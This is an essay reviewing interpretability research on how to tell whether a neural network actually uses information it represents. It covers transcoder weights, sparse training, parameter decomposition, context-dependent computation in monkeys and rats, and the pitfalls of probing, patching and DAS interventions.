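A large weight can also be misleading because another path cancels its effect. One of the transcoder's features is active on newlines in code, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations. Its largest positive weights on the direct path come from positions in the text. The weight from the newline token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. If we read only these weights, we might conclude that the feature mainly tracks position.

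Position also reaches the feature through attention. When Turner and colleagues plotted this contribution against the direct one across 271 texts, the fitted line had a slope of −0.993 (r² = 0.912), so an increase in one came with an almost equal decrease in the other. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needed to become active. Either set of position weights alone would suggest that the feature depends strongly on position, but that dependence mostly disappears when we add the two contributions.

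Attention activates the feature by bringing information from earlier tokens that indicate code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but negative direct weights keep the feature off for the other whitespace. For instance, if attention adds 5 and the feature needs 4 to become active, a direct weight of −3 from a space keeps it off. These negative weights and the small newline weight were among the most useful inputs to the feature, although their sizes alone gave little indication of how they worked together.

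Both measures test one weight at a time, which could mislead when two inputs cancel each other. Removing one position input would leave the other uncancelled and might increase the loss, while removing both might change very little. We could then call each weight helpful even though the pair does almost nothing.

### How much of the model can go

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats.

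| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

An increase of 0.011 nats lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%, and 0.070 lowers it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But keeping only the most effective 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, severely hurt performance.

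Most of the connections can be removed, but a one-layer model still has tens of millions left. A better measure of importance probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of those estimates were too close to zero for the researchers to be sure of the sign, but the clearly helpful weights alone made up tens of percent of the sample.

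Most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% account for 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. These totals are sums of each weight's benefit when it alone is removed, so they may not predict the result of removing many together. Even 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

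Within each kind of connection, the most effective weight was always helpful, and it was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness, and the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. A researcher who finds an extremely effective connection can therefore be fairly confident that it is useful, at least in this model, but for most connections effectiveness alone doesn't show whether they are useful.

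Turner and colleagues think a different set of features might give a sparser description. Suppose 1,000 French word endings should each raise the logits of 1,000 French word beginnings. Connecting every pair directly takes a million virtual weights, all of them useful. With a single intermediate unit for "the last word was French", 2,000 weights would be enough. Some of their transcoder's features also responded to several unrelated things, which can make useful connections look like noise.

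### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to prevent most connections from forming. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

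The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning method searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could still do it with every other unit held at its average activity. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

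In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects that a string has opened and another distinguishes the two kinds of mark. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, even in the unpruned model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

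*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on children's stories. The circuits were again usually smaller than in an ordinary model, but the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model didn't do. Drori made up a task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, while the normal version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.

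The circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model. In one, an attention head that normally attended to a person's name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The head still worked because the only information left for it to copy came from the name. One unit in another circuit detected questions, but its activity in the full model didn't distinguish questions from other sentences.

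Drori's clearest evidence comes from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori pruned the model on such sentences and then tested it on sentences with two men or two women. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 circuits that had passed the training test gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

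Drori blames the pruning method, not the sparse training. He set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and he now thinks that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits. In a reply to his post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition offers the explanation that a search can remove important units whose effects happen to cancel in just the way needed for the right answer.

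Studying one weight at a time avoids having to search for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short rules for when a weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text, and its opposite no more than 25%. About 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had a rule that passed reliably, as did 10% in Drori's sparse model. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5% in Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter had such a rule. Sparse training helps a good deal, but most of the non-zero weights still have no simple description of this kind.

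Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect to use the method to train or fully interpret the most capable models.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition works on a model that someone has already trained. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

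W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As in singular value decomposition, each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. But there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate connections that share dimensions. The aim is for the pieces to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any one input.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD addresses the cancellation problem by requiring that the model still work when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. If one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by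 2. VPD therefore has to count both as necessary.

The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token position. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the necessary pieces, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Many of the pieces in attention layers had recognisable roles and spanned several heads, so examining one head at a time would have shown only part of each piece.

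The "unnecessary" pieces still had some effect on the output. When the adversary had 20 steps to choose which of them to remove, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25, a drastic change. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every attack. Each unused circuit adds a little random interference, and an adversary can pick the combination in which these small effects add up. They don't yet know how much robustness to require.

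VPD has also done poorly in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one weight matrix from each of three models and used a language model to judge the pieces. They gave it four texts in which a piece was active and one that belonged to a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

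| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one describes what the model does. Their method therefore learns features from the model's activations while it splits the matrix into pieces, and it uses each piece only when its feature is active. In Qwen3-8B, removing the pieces associated with a feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing random pieces did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But they left out VPD's requirement that the model still work when any combination of unused pieces is removed, so their pieces may be easier to interpret without fully accounting for what the model needs.

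Olah and colleagues raise the more basic objection that connections may not add up in the way these methods assume. Suppose a network has to double two features, which it represents as opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if we gave each feature its own piece with a weight of 2, the pieces would add up to 4. We could treat the shared weight as one piece, but they point out that in other cases the weights are only partly shared and have different values.

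Parameter decomposition has recovered the right mechanisms in toy models, including some with superposition. But according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether it separates useful connections from interference in a model where the interference is known. Even a successful decomposition would not show which pieces interact, and Turner and colleagues note that the virtual weights between pieces would contain interference too.

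## Nonlinear and context-dependent use

A connection can be useful and still do nothing on most inputs, because its effect depends on what else is active. A neuron that reads two signals, z and c, each either 0 or 1, is enough to show this:

y = max(0, z + c − 1)

The weight on z is always 1. When c is 0, y is 0 whatever z is, and when c is 1, y equals z. A linear probe could decode z equally well in both cases.

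Suppose c is 1 in 1% of texts. Switching z from 0 to 1 then raises the first neuron's activity, y, by 0.01 on average. A second neuron with activity 0.01z would have the same average increase. If each unit of activity adds 5 to a token's logit, the switch multiplies the token's odds by about 150 in 1% of texts through the first neuron, and by 1.05 in every text through the second. We can tell the two neurons apart by averaging the squared changes in activity, which gives 0.01 for the first and 0.0001 for the second.

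The weights reveal that z matters only when c is on, but they don't reveal how often that happens.

### Gates in attention and normalisation

Attention works similarly, since a head copies a property only to the extent that it attends to the property's position. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the property is at the first. If a different query raises the first position's score from 5 below the second's to 5 above, the property's contribution becomes 148 times as large, although the value and output matrices are the same.

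As with the entropy neurons, normalisation lets a direction affect components that don't read it. The sign of this effect can depend on the rest of the vector. Suppose a neuron reads only the second number of a vector that has been divided by its length. It receives 0.8 for both (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Adding 1 to the first number lowers the neuron's input to 0.71 for (3, 4) and raises it to 0.89 for (−3, 4).

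For a single text, we can record which neurons fired, where each head attended and how much normalisation rescaled each vector. If we hold these quantities fixed in a model with neurons like the one above, the rest of the calculation is linear, so we can work out exactly what z contributed. But this leaves out any effect z could have by changing these quantities. When c is 1 and z is 0, the neuron doesn't fire, so the calculation shows no effect from z, even though switching z on would make the neuron fire.

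### Relevant and irrelevant evidence in prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists encountered the same problem in monkeys. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to watch a patch of moving, coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated which to report. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps select eye movements.

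They used regression to find the directions in which population activity changed with motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice. Strong motion during the colour task moved activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion did during the motion task, but it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the moderate motion had a large one. A decoder would therefore have found plenty of information about motion when the monkey was ignoring it. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information, using a different method.

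The motion direction and the choice direction each stayed nearly the same across the two tasks, so the angle between them couldn't explain why motion affected the choice in only one. The evidence about colour was less clear, because in one monkey colour-related activity closely resembled choice-related activity, and it was uncertain whether the brain had filtered out irrelevant colour before it reached the area.

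To find a mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, in which neurons feed back on one another, to do a similar task. The network received motion, colour and context signals, and a weighted sum of its neurons' activity gave the answer. Its weights were the same in both contexts, but the context signal moved its activity into a different range, where its nonlinear neurons responded differently to the same input.

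The trained network had a row of nearly stable states, called a line attractor, and its position along the line recorded the evidence so far. A pulse of evidence pushed the activity off the line, and the activity then settled back, possibly at a new point. For small pushes,

movement along the line = s·i

where i is the push and s is a "selection vector" that depends on how the neurons interact in the current context. Suppose the line runs along the first of two dimensions and a pulse of motion gives i = (0, 1). If s is (1, 1) in the motion task, the activity settles one unit further along. If s is (1, 0) in the colour task, it returns to where it started. In both tasks, motion is equally decodable just after the pulse, and its direction has a cosine of zero with the choice direction.

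### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Changing the input can produce the same result. In the example, s could stay at (1, 1) while the pulse changed from (0, 1) in the motion task to (−1, 1) in the colour task. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed that the difference between the two contexts always splits into two parts:

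Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

A bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ means the difference between them. The first part comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the network's dynamics. The change in input can be divided further into a component parallel to the line, which affects the decision immediately, and a component perpendicular to it, whose effect builds up gradually.

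They trained 1,000 recurrent networks, and most relied on changing s, as Mante and colleagues had reported. But they could also build networks that used any mixture of the mechanisms, and the population activity in these networks looked much like the animals'.

Mante and colleagues studied their network by approximating it with linear equations. Pagan and colleagues point out that this approximation could not have revealed a change in the input. So even with all the weights, the researchers could have missed a mechanism that their description of the network was unable to represent.

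Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of sound pulses, and recorded neural activity in seven of them. The effect of context on the neural response to a pulse was immediate in some cases and gradual in others, sometimes within the same rat. If the effect is gradual, a pulse just before the decision has little time to affect the choice. The rats' choices fitted this prediction, with a correlation of −0.73 between the neural and behavioural measures.

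*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) reports the same ambiguity in the original monkey recordings. A model whose dynamics changed with context and a model whose inputs changed with context fitted the data about equally well. A model in which neither could change fitted substantially worse.

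In an artificial network, researchers can calculate s and i for each context and test a proposed mechanism by editing the connections. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) reduced trained networks to much smaller circuits and found that context signals suppressed responses to irrelevant evidence. They then changed the full networks' connections in ways suggested by the small circuits, and behaviour changed as predicted.

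### Features that are not single directions

Some properties need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months, in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles when they add a number of days or months to a date.

If the days are evenly spaced around a circle and Monday is at angle 0, a day at angle α has coordinates (cos α, sin α). A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. To add some number of days, we rotate by an angle θ, and the first coordinate of the answer is

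cos(α + θ) = cos α cos θ − sin α sin θ

So the starting day's first coordinate has a weight of 0.62 when we add one day and −0.90 when we add three. If we are equally likely to add any number from 0 to 6, both weights in the formula average exactly zero. Someone who looked only at the averaged derivative would conclude that the starting day doesn't matter, although the answer always depends on it.

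The shape of a set of activations can also suggest information that the model doesn't use. Researchers usually find the weekday circle by averaging the activations for each day and drawing a smooth curve through the averages. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles respect a continuous notion of time, which would give the points between the days a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

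Moving the activation for a day around the curve at layer 2 in equal steps hardly changed the model's predictions near each day but changed them quickly between days. A derivative calculated at Monday would therefore underestimate the effect of moving all the way to Tuesday. In ordinary web text, the activations at weekday names formed seven clusters, with few between them.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and checked what hour it predicted. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" towards a neighbouring day had almost no effect on the hour. An equally large push off the curve, in a direction that separated late hours from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Mentioning a time of day shifted activations along the curve by up to 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, but phrases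 such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. A decoder could pick up the small shift for time of day, but the steering experiment provided no evidence that the model uses it.

### Nonlinear decoders that fit any algorithm

If a property isn't linearly decodable, a researcher can try a more flexible decoder and then intervene on what it finds. One way to do this has four steps:

1. A reversible map φ translates the activations into a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold a particular variable.
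2. The researcher replaces those numbers with the ones from a run on a different input.
3. The inverse of φ translates the result back into activations, and the network continues from there.
4. The researcher checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

The researcher trains φ to make these predictions come true as often as possible, then scores it on new examples.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no limit on φ and under fairly mild assumptions, this method can match any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons in each layer to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

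Because every input has its own activation vector, φ can in effect identify the input and compute any variable from it. When the researcher swaps that variable, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map does the calculation, and the network only converts that activation into an output.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They used sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink, and a variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the interventions succeeded essentially 100% of the time in Pythia models whose weights were still random. The method could also match the two smallest models to the algorithm, although they never learned the task even after full training. The scores of linear maps followed the largest model's ability more closely as it learned, but were sometimes higher than the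 model's own.

So a successful nonlinear intervention doesn't by itself show that the network computes or uses the variable. One check is to run the same test on a random network. Another is to test the maps on new kinds of examples, since they failed when Sutter and colleagues used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem doesn't apply if φ is restricted to linear maps, but that restriction also rules out variables that the network uses nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

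With the weights, we can also look for the neurons that do the nonlinear step. For example, the two neurons max(0, u + v) and max(0, −u − v) from the section on algebra detect whether u and v are equal. If we can identify these neurons and show that the output depends on them, we don't have to worry that a fitted map did the calculation instead. This seems to me the most convincing evidence for nonlinear use, but it requires finding the neurons.

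### Hard searches with every weight given

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find such neurons when the researcher has an MLP's complete weights. "Fast" in this table means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Fast |
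| Can some group of at most u neurons produce the network's output on this input by itself? | NP-complete |
| Does removing some group of at most u neurons change the output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Can some group of at most u neurons match the network on every possible input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |

No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The easy question in the table is about what neurons respond to, as in decoding, while the hard questions are about which neurons the output depends on.

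A large model has too many groups of neurons to check each one. For example, the MLP neurons after layer 2 of Qwen3-8B form roughly 10²⁶ groups of five. A shortcut might avoid checking them all, but the proofs show that a shortcut that always works is unlikely. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problems remain hard in shallow networks, and that even finding approximately the smallest group is hard.

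An easier problem is to find a group that produces the right output and one neuron that the group needs to do so. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The group just before that change produces the right output, and it needs the last neuron removed. Other neurons in the group may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods, which also remove components step by step, solve this easier problem. That would explain why their circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

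These results are about the hardest cases. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. For questions about particular inputs, researchers can still translate the search into a standard logic problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

### Proofs that cover every input

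A proof about every possible input covers the rare contexts that experiments on a sample of texts can miss, such as the 1% in which z matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers. Each model had one attention head and no MLP, and its task was to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

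The researchers could run all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, but they wanted shorter proofs because exhaustive checking is impossible for larger models. They found from the weights that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4.

One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them, so there are far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation of how the model works, such as the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

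| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how attention grows with size | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first proof takes about four million times as much computation as the second, which still guarantees high accuracy. But a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows the model to be wrong on up to 4.7% of inputs, so it can't rule out a failure that occurs whenever c is 1, if c is 1 in only 1% of cases.

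The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. If 100 errors each add or subtract 0.01 at random, their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. Their models had no normalisation, so the softmax in a single attention head was the only nonlinear step before the output.

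## Interventions on decoded directions

When a network is too large for such proofs, researchers can change a decoded direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Let d be a direction of length 1, and let a = h·d be the amount of it in an activation vector h. Erasing the direction, as in the ablation of a probe's direction, sets a to 0. There are two other common edits:

- Push: h_new = h + c d, where the researcher chooses c
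- Patch: h_new = h + (a′ − a) d, where a′ is the amount in a run on another input

Pushing, patching and erasing affect the neuron that reads grammatical number differently. With a threshold of 5, the neuron fires only if a researcher pushes a well beyond its normal range. Patching moves a only between −1 and 1, so the neuron stays silent. Pushing can therefore reveal an effect that a does not have in its normal range, while patching tests for effects within that range. With a threshold of 1, patching changes the verb after either kind of subject. Erasing changes it only after a plural subject, because the neuron is already silent after a singular one.

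With full access to the network, a researcher can make these edits exactly, at any layer and token position, and repeat them with a hundred random directions for comparison using little compute. But an exact edit can still target the wrong direction, layer or token position.

### Erasing a property

Much of this work started with amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information a probe had found and measured how much worse the model did its task. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property being probed.

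Removing a property can take more than erasing the probe's direction. In the earlier example, number (s) and tense (n) produce the activations (s + n, n), and the probe's filter for number is (1, −1). Erasing along the filter leaves

(n + s/2, n + s/2)

The original probe now always gives zero, but a new one can still identify number 75% of the time. We could erase the new probe's direction too, but that would leave nothing, so tense would be gone as well. As in Harding's test for use, an erasure should be both complete (no information about the property remains) and selective (other information survives). In this example we can achieve both by measuring s with the filter and subtracting it along the pattern, (1, 0):

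(s + n, n) − s(1, 0) = (n, n)

### Editing in the right place

The result of an edit also depends on the layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, which it learned to do perfectly. The model has a token for each image patch and an extra token, CLS, which usually supplies the final answer. Huang and Chang patched tokens between the two images in each of 20 pairs, such as an image with two objects and a copy with one object removed.

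Their most interesting test used the object that appeared in both images. In the middle layers, copying that object's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes decoded the count poorly from object tokens there. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token were about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

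Part of this follows from the wiring alone. If the classifier reads only the CLS token, nothing in the object tokens after the last attention layer can reach the answer. The middle-layer result is more informative. Each object token may have contained only part of the information about the count. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with four objects into one with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2, not to 4. The middle-layer CLS patch could therefore have failed even if the model used the count there, since later layers could still add information from the unpatched object tokens.

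Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. Linear probes could partly recover how deeply nested a position was (correlation 0.67) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting (0.35). The researchers then measured accuracy on brackets that were at least ten positions from their partners:

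| Edit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Erase two directions for distance | 0.0 points |
| Erase two random directions | −19.7 points |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 points |
| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 points |

(The last two rows come from models trained on harder versions of the task.) Erasing depth also had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes to the output of the last layer, after attention had already found the matching bracket, and they seem to have erased the directions there too. If so, they tested only whether the unembedding used those directions, and the models could still use depth or distance before that point.

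An experiment in an appendix supports this reading. When Sharma and colleagues removed the distance directions from the attention head's queries and keys instead, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. They removed 8 to 32 dimensions and report no comparison with removing random dimensions, so some of the drop may come from general damage.

The same appendix checks the method on the type of the matching bracket, which the model needs to choose the right closing bracket. A probe could identify the type with 100% accuracy, yet erasing the direction it found did much less damage than blocking attention. The erasure may have left most of the information in place, since the models had at least 20 types of bracket to distinguish. Because erasing something the model clearly needs had so little effect, we can't conclude much from the small effect of erasing depth.

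### Choosing between directions

A probe's accuracy also doesn't determine which direction to edit. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) sorted Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions into three kinds: missing knowledge, faulty reasoning, and "overthinking", where the model usually got the question right but went wrong in one long response. Probe weights classified the errors with 51.2% accuracy and differences between average activations with 51.5%, where chance is 33.3%. But the two methods gave quite different directions, as we'd expect, because probe weights are filters and differences between averages are patterns.

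Liu then tried to correct the overthinking errors by adding fixed directions to the residual stream. Liu tested 29 versions of this edit on 1,273 questions, and accuracy stayed about the same. A similar edit did change how often the model refused requests, so the code evidently worked. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The direction therefore overlapped with something the model needed, even though pushing along it didn't correct mistakes.

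I don't think the failed corrections are strong evidence about whether the model uses information about overthinking. The probe for overthinking was 71.6% accurate, but always guessing the more common class would have been 66.7% accurate. Liu also took the activations from the end of finished responses, when it was too late to change the answer. At the end of the question, a probe did little better than chance. Even a perfect signal that something has gone wrong might not contain the right answer. The added vector was the same for every question, although the right answer differs from question to question.

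*Decodability is Not Causality* uses a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a single truthfulness probe into parts. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. The researchers ranked the features by their dot product with the probe's filter, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.

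As described earlier, removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answers much more often than removing those that only the probe relied on. The probe's score shifted more when the researchers removed the probe-only features (24%) than when they removed the shared ones (5%). Across 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The consistent direction of these changes suggests that the removal had a specific effect rather than damaging the model generally.

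The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The method also favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The dot product with the filter doesn't account for how active each feature is. When the researchers took activity into account, removing the probe's top 16 features changed 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%.

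### A patch that creates its own effect

Researchers can also search for a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching in its value from another input makes the model answer as if it had received that input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a search can succeed where the network doesn't use the information.

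Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input, but the output weights give it no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third contributes to the output.

Now patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units:

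1. The two hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the direction is (2, 2, 0). All of it comes from the first unit.
3. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The patch gives exactly the result we'd expect if the direction contained the network's copy of the input, but it works by setting the second unit to 2, a value no input can produce. Patching either unit alone would not change the output, because the output weights ignore the first unit and patching the second would replace 0 with 0.

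Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about John, Mary and the drink. The inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the mover heads a signal about which name came first. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the MLP's 3,072 neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in logits, so 100% means a tie and anything above that favours the wrong name:

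| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part that they ignore | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that three mover heads' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

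The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Because the weights are known, the researchers could split the learned direction exactly into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. The two parts are about equally long, but the sentences differed mostly along the part with no effect. The patch turned that difference into a change along the part that affects the output. Copying the MLP's entire activity slightly increased the right name's lead.

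Another control counts just as strongly against the MLP direction. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction there, with an even stronger effect. The evidence for the residual direction was much stronger. Removing the part of it that has no effect on the mover heads' queries made little difference, and the direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names.

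Fact editing may work in a similar way. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers found MLP directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In most cases, the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero. This could explain why others could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that splitting a direction in this way can make a good direction fail the test. In the copying network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. By their calculation, patching only the first part from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, 20% of the full change, so the test would reject the third unit even though it is the only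 one that does the copying.

This counterexample depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov, Lange and Nanda patch along a direction of length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make it larger. The test still fails in this network, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so the readable part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1), and the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, which makes the test more useful there.

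They are right more generally that activations can vary with the inputs along directions that later weights map to zero. The pattern for a property that the network uses can therefore have a large component that has no effect on later computation. They describe such cases as facts about the geometry of representations and reject the word "illusion".

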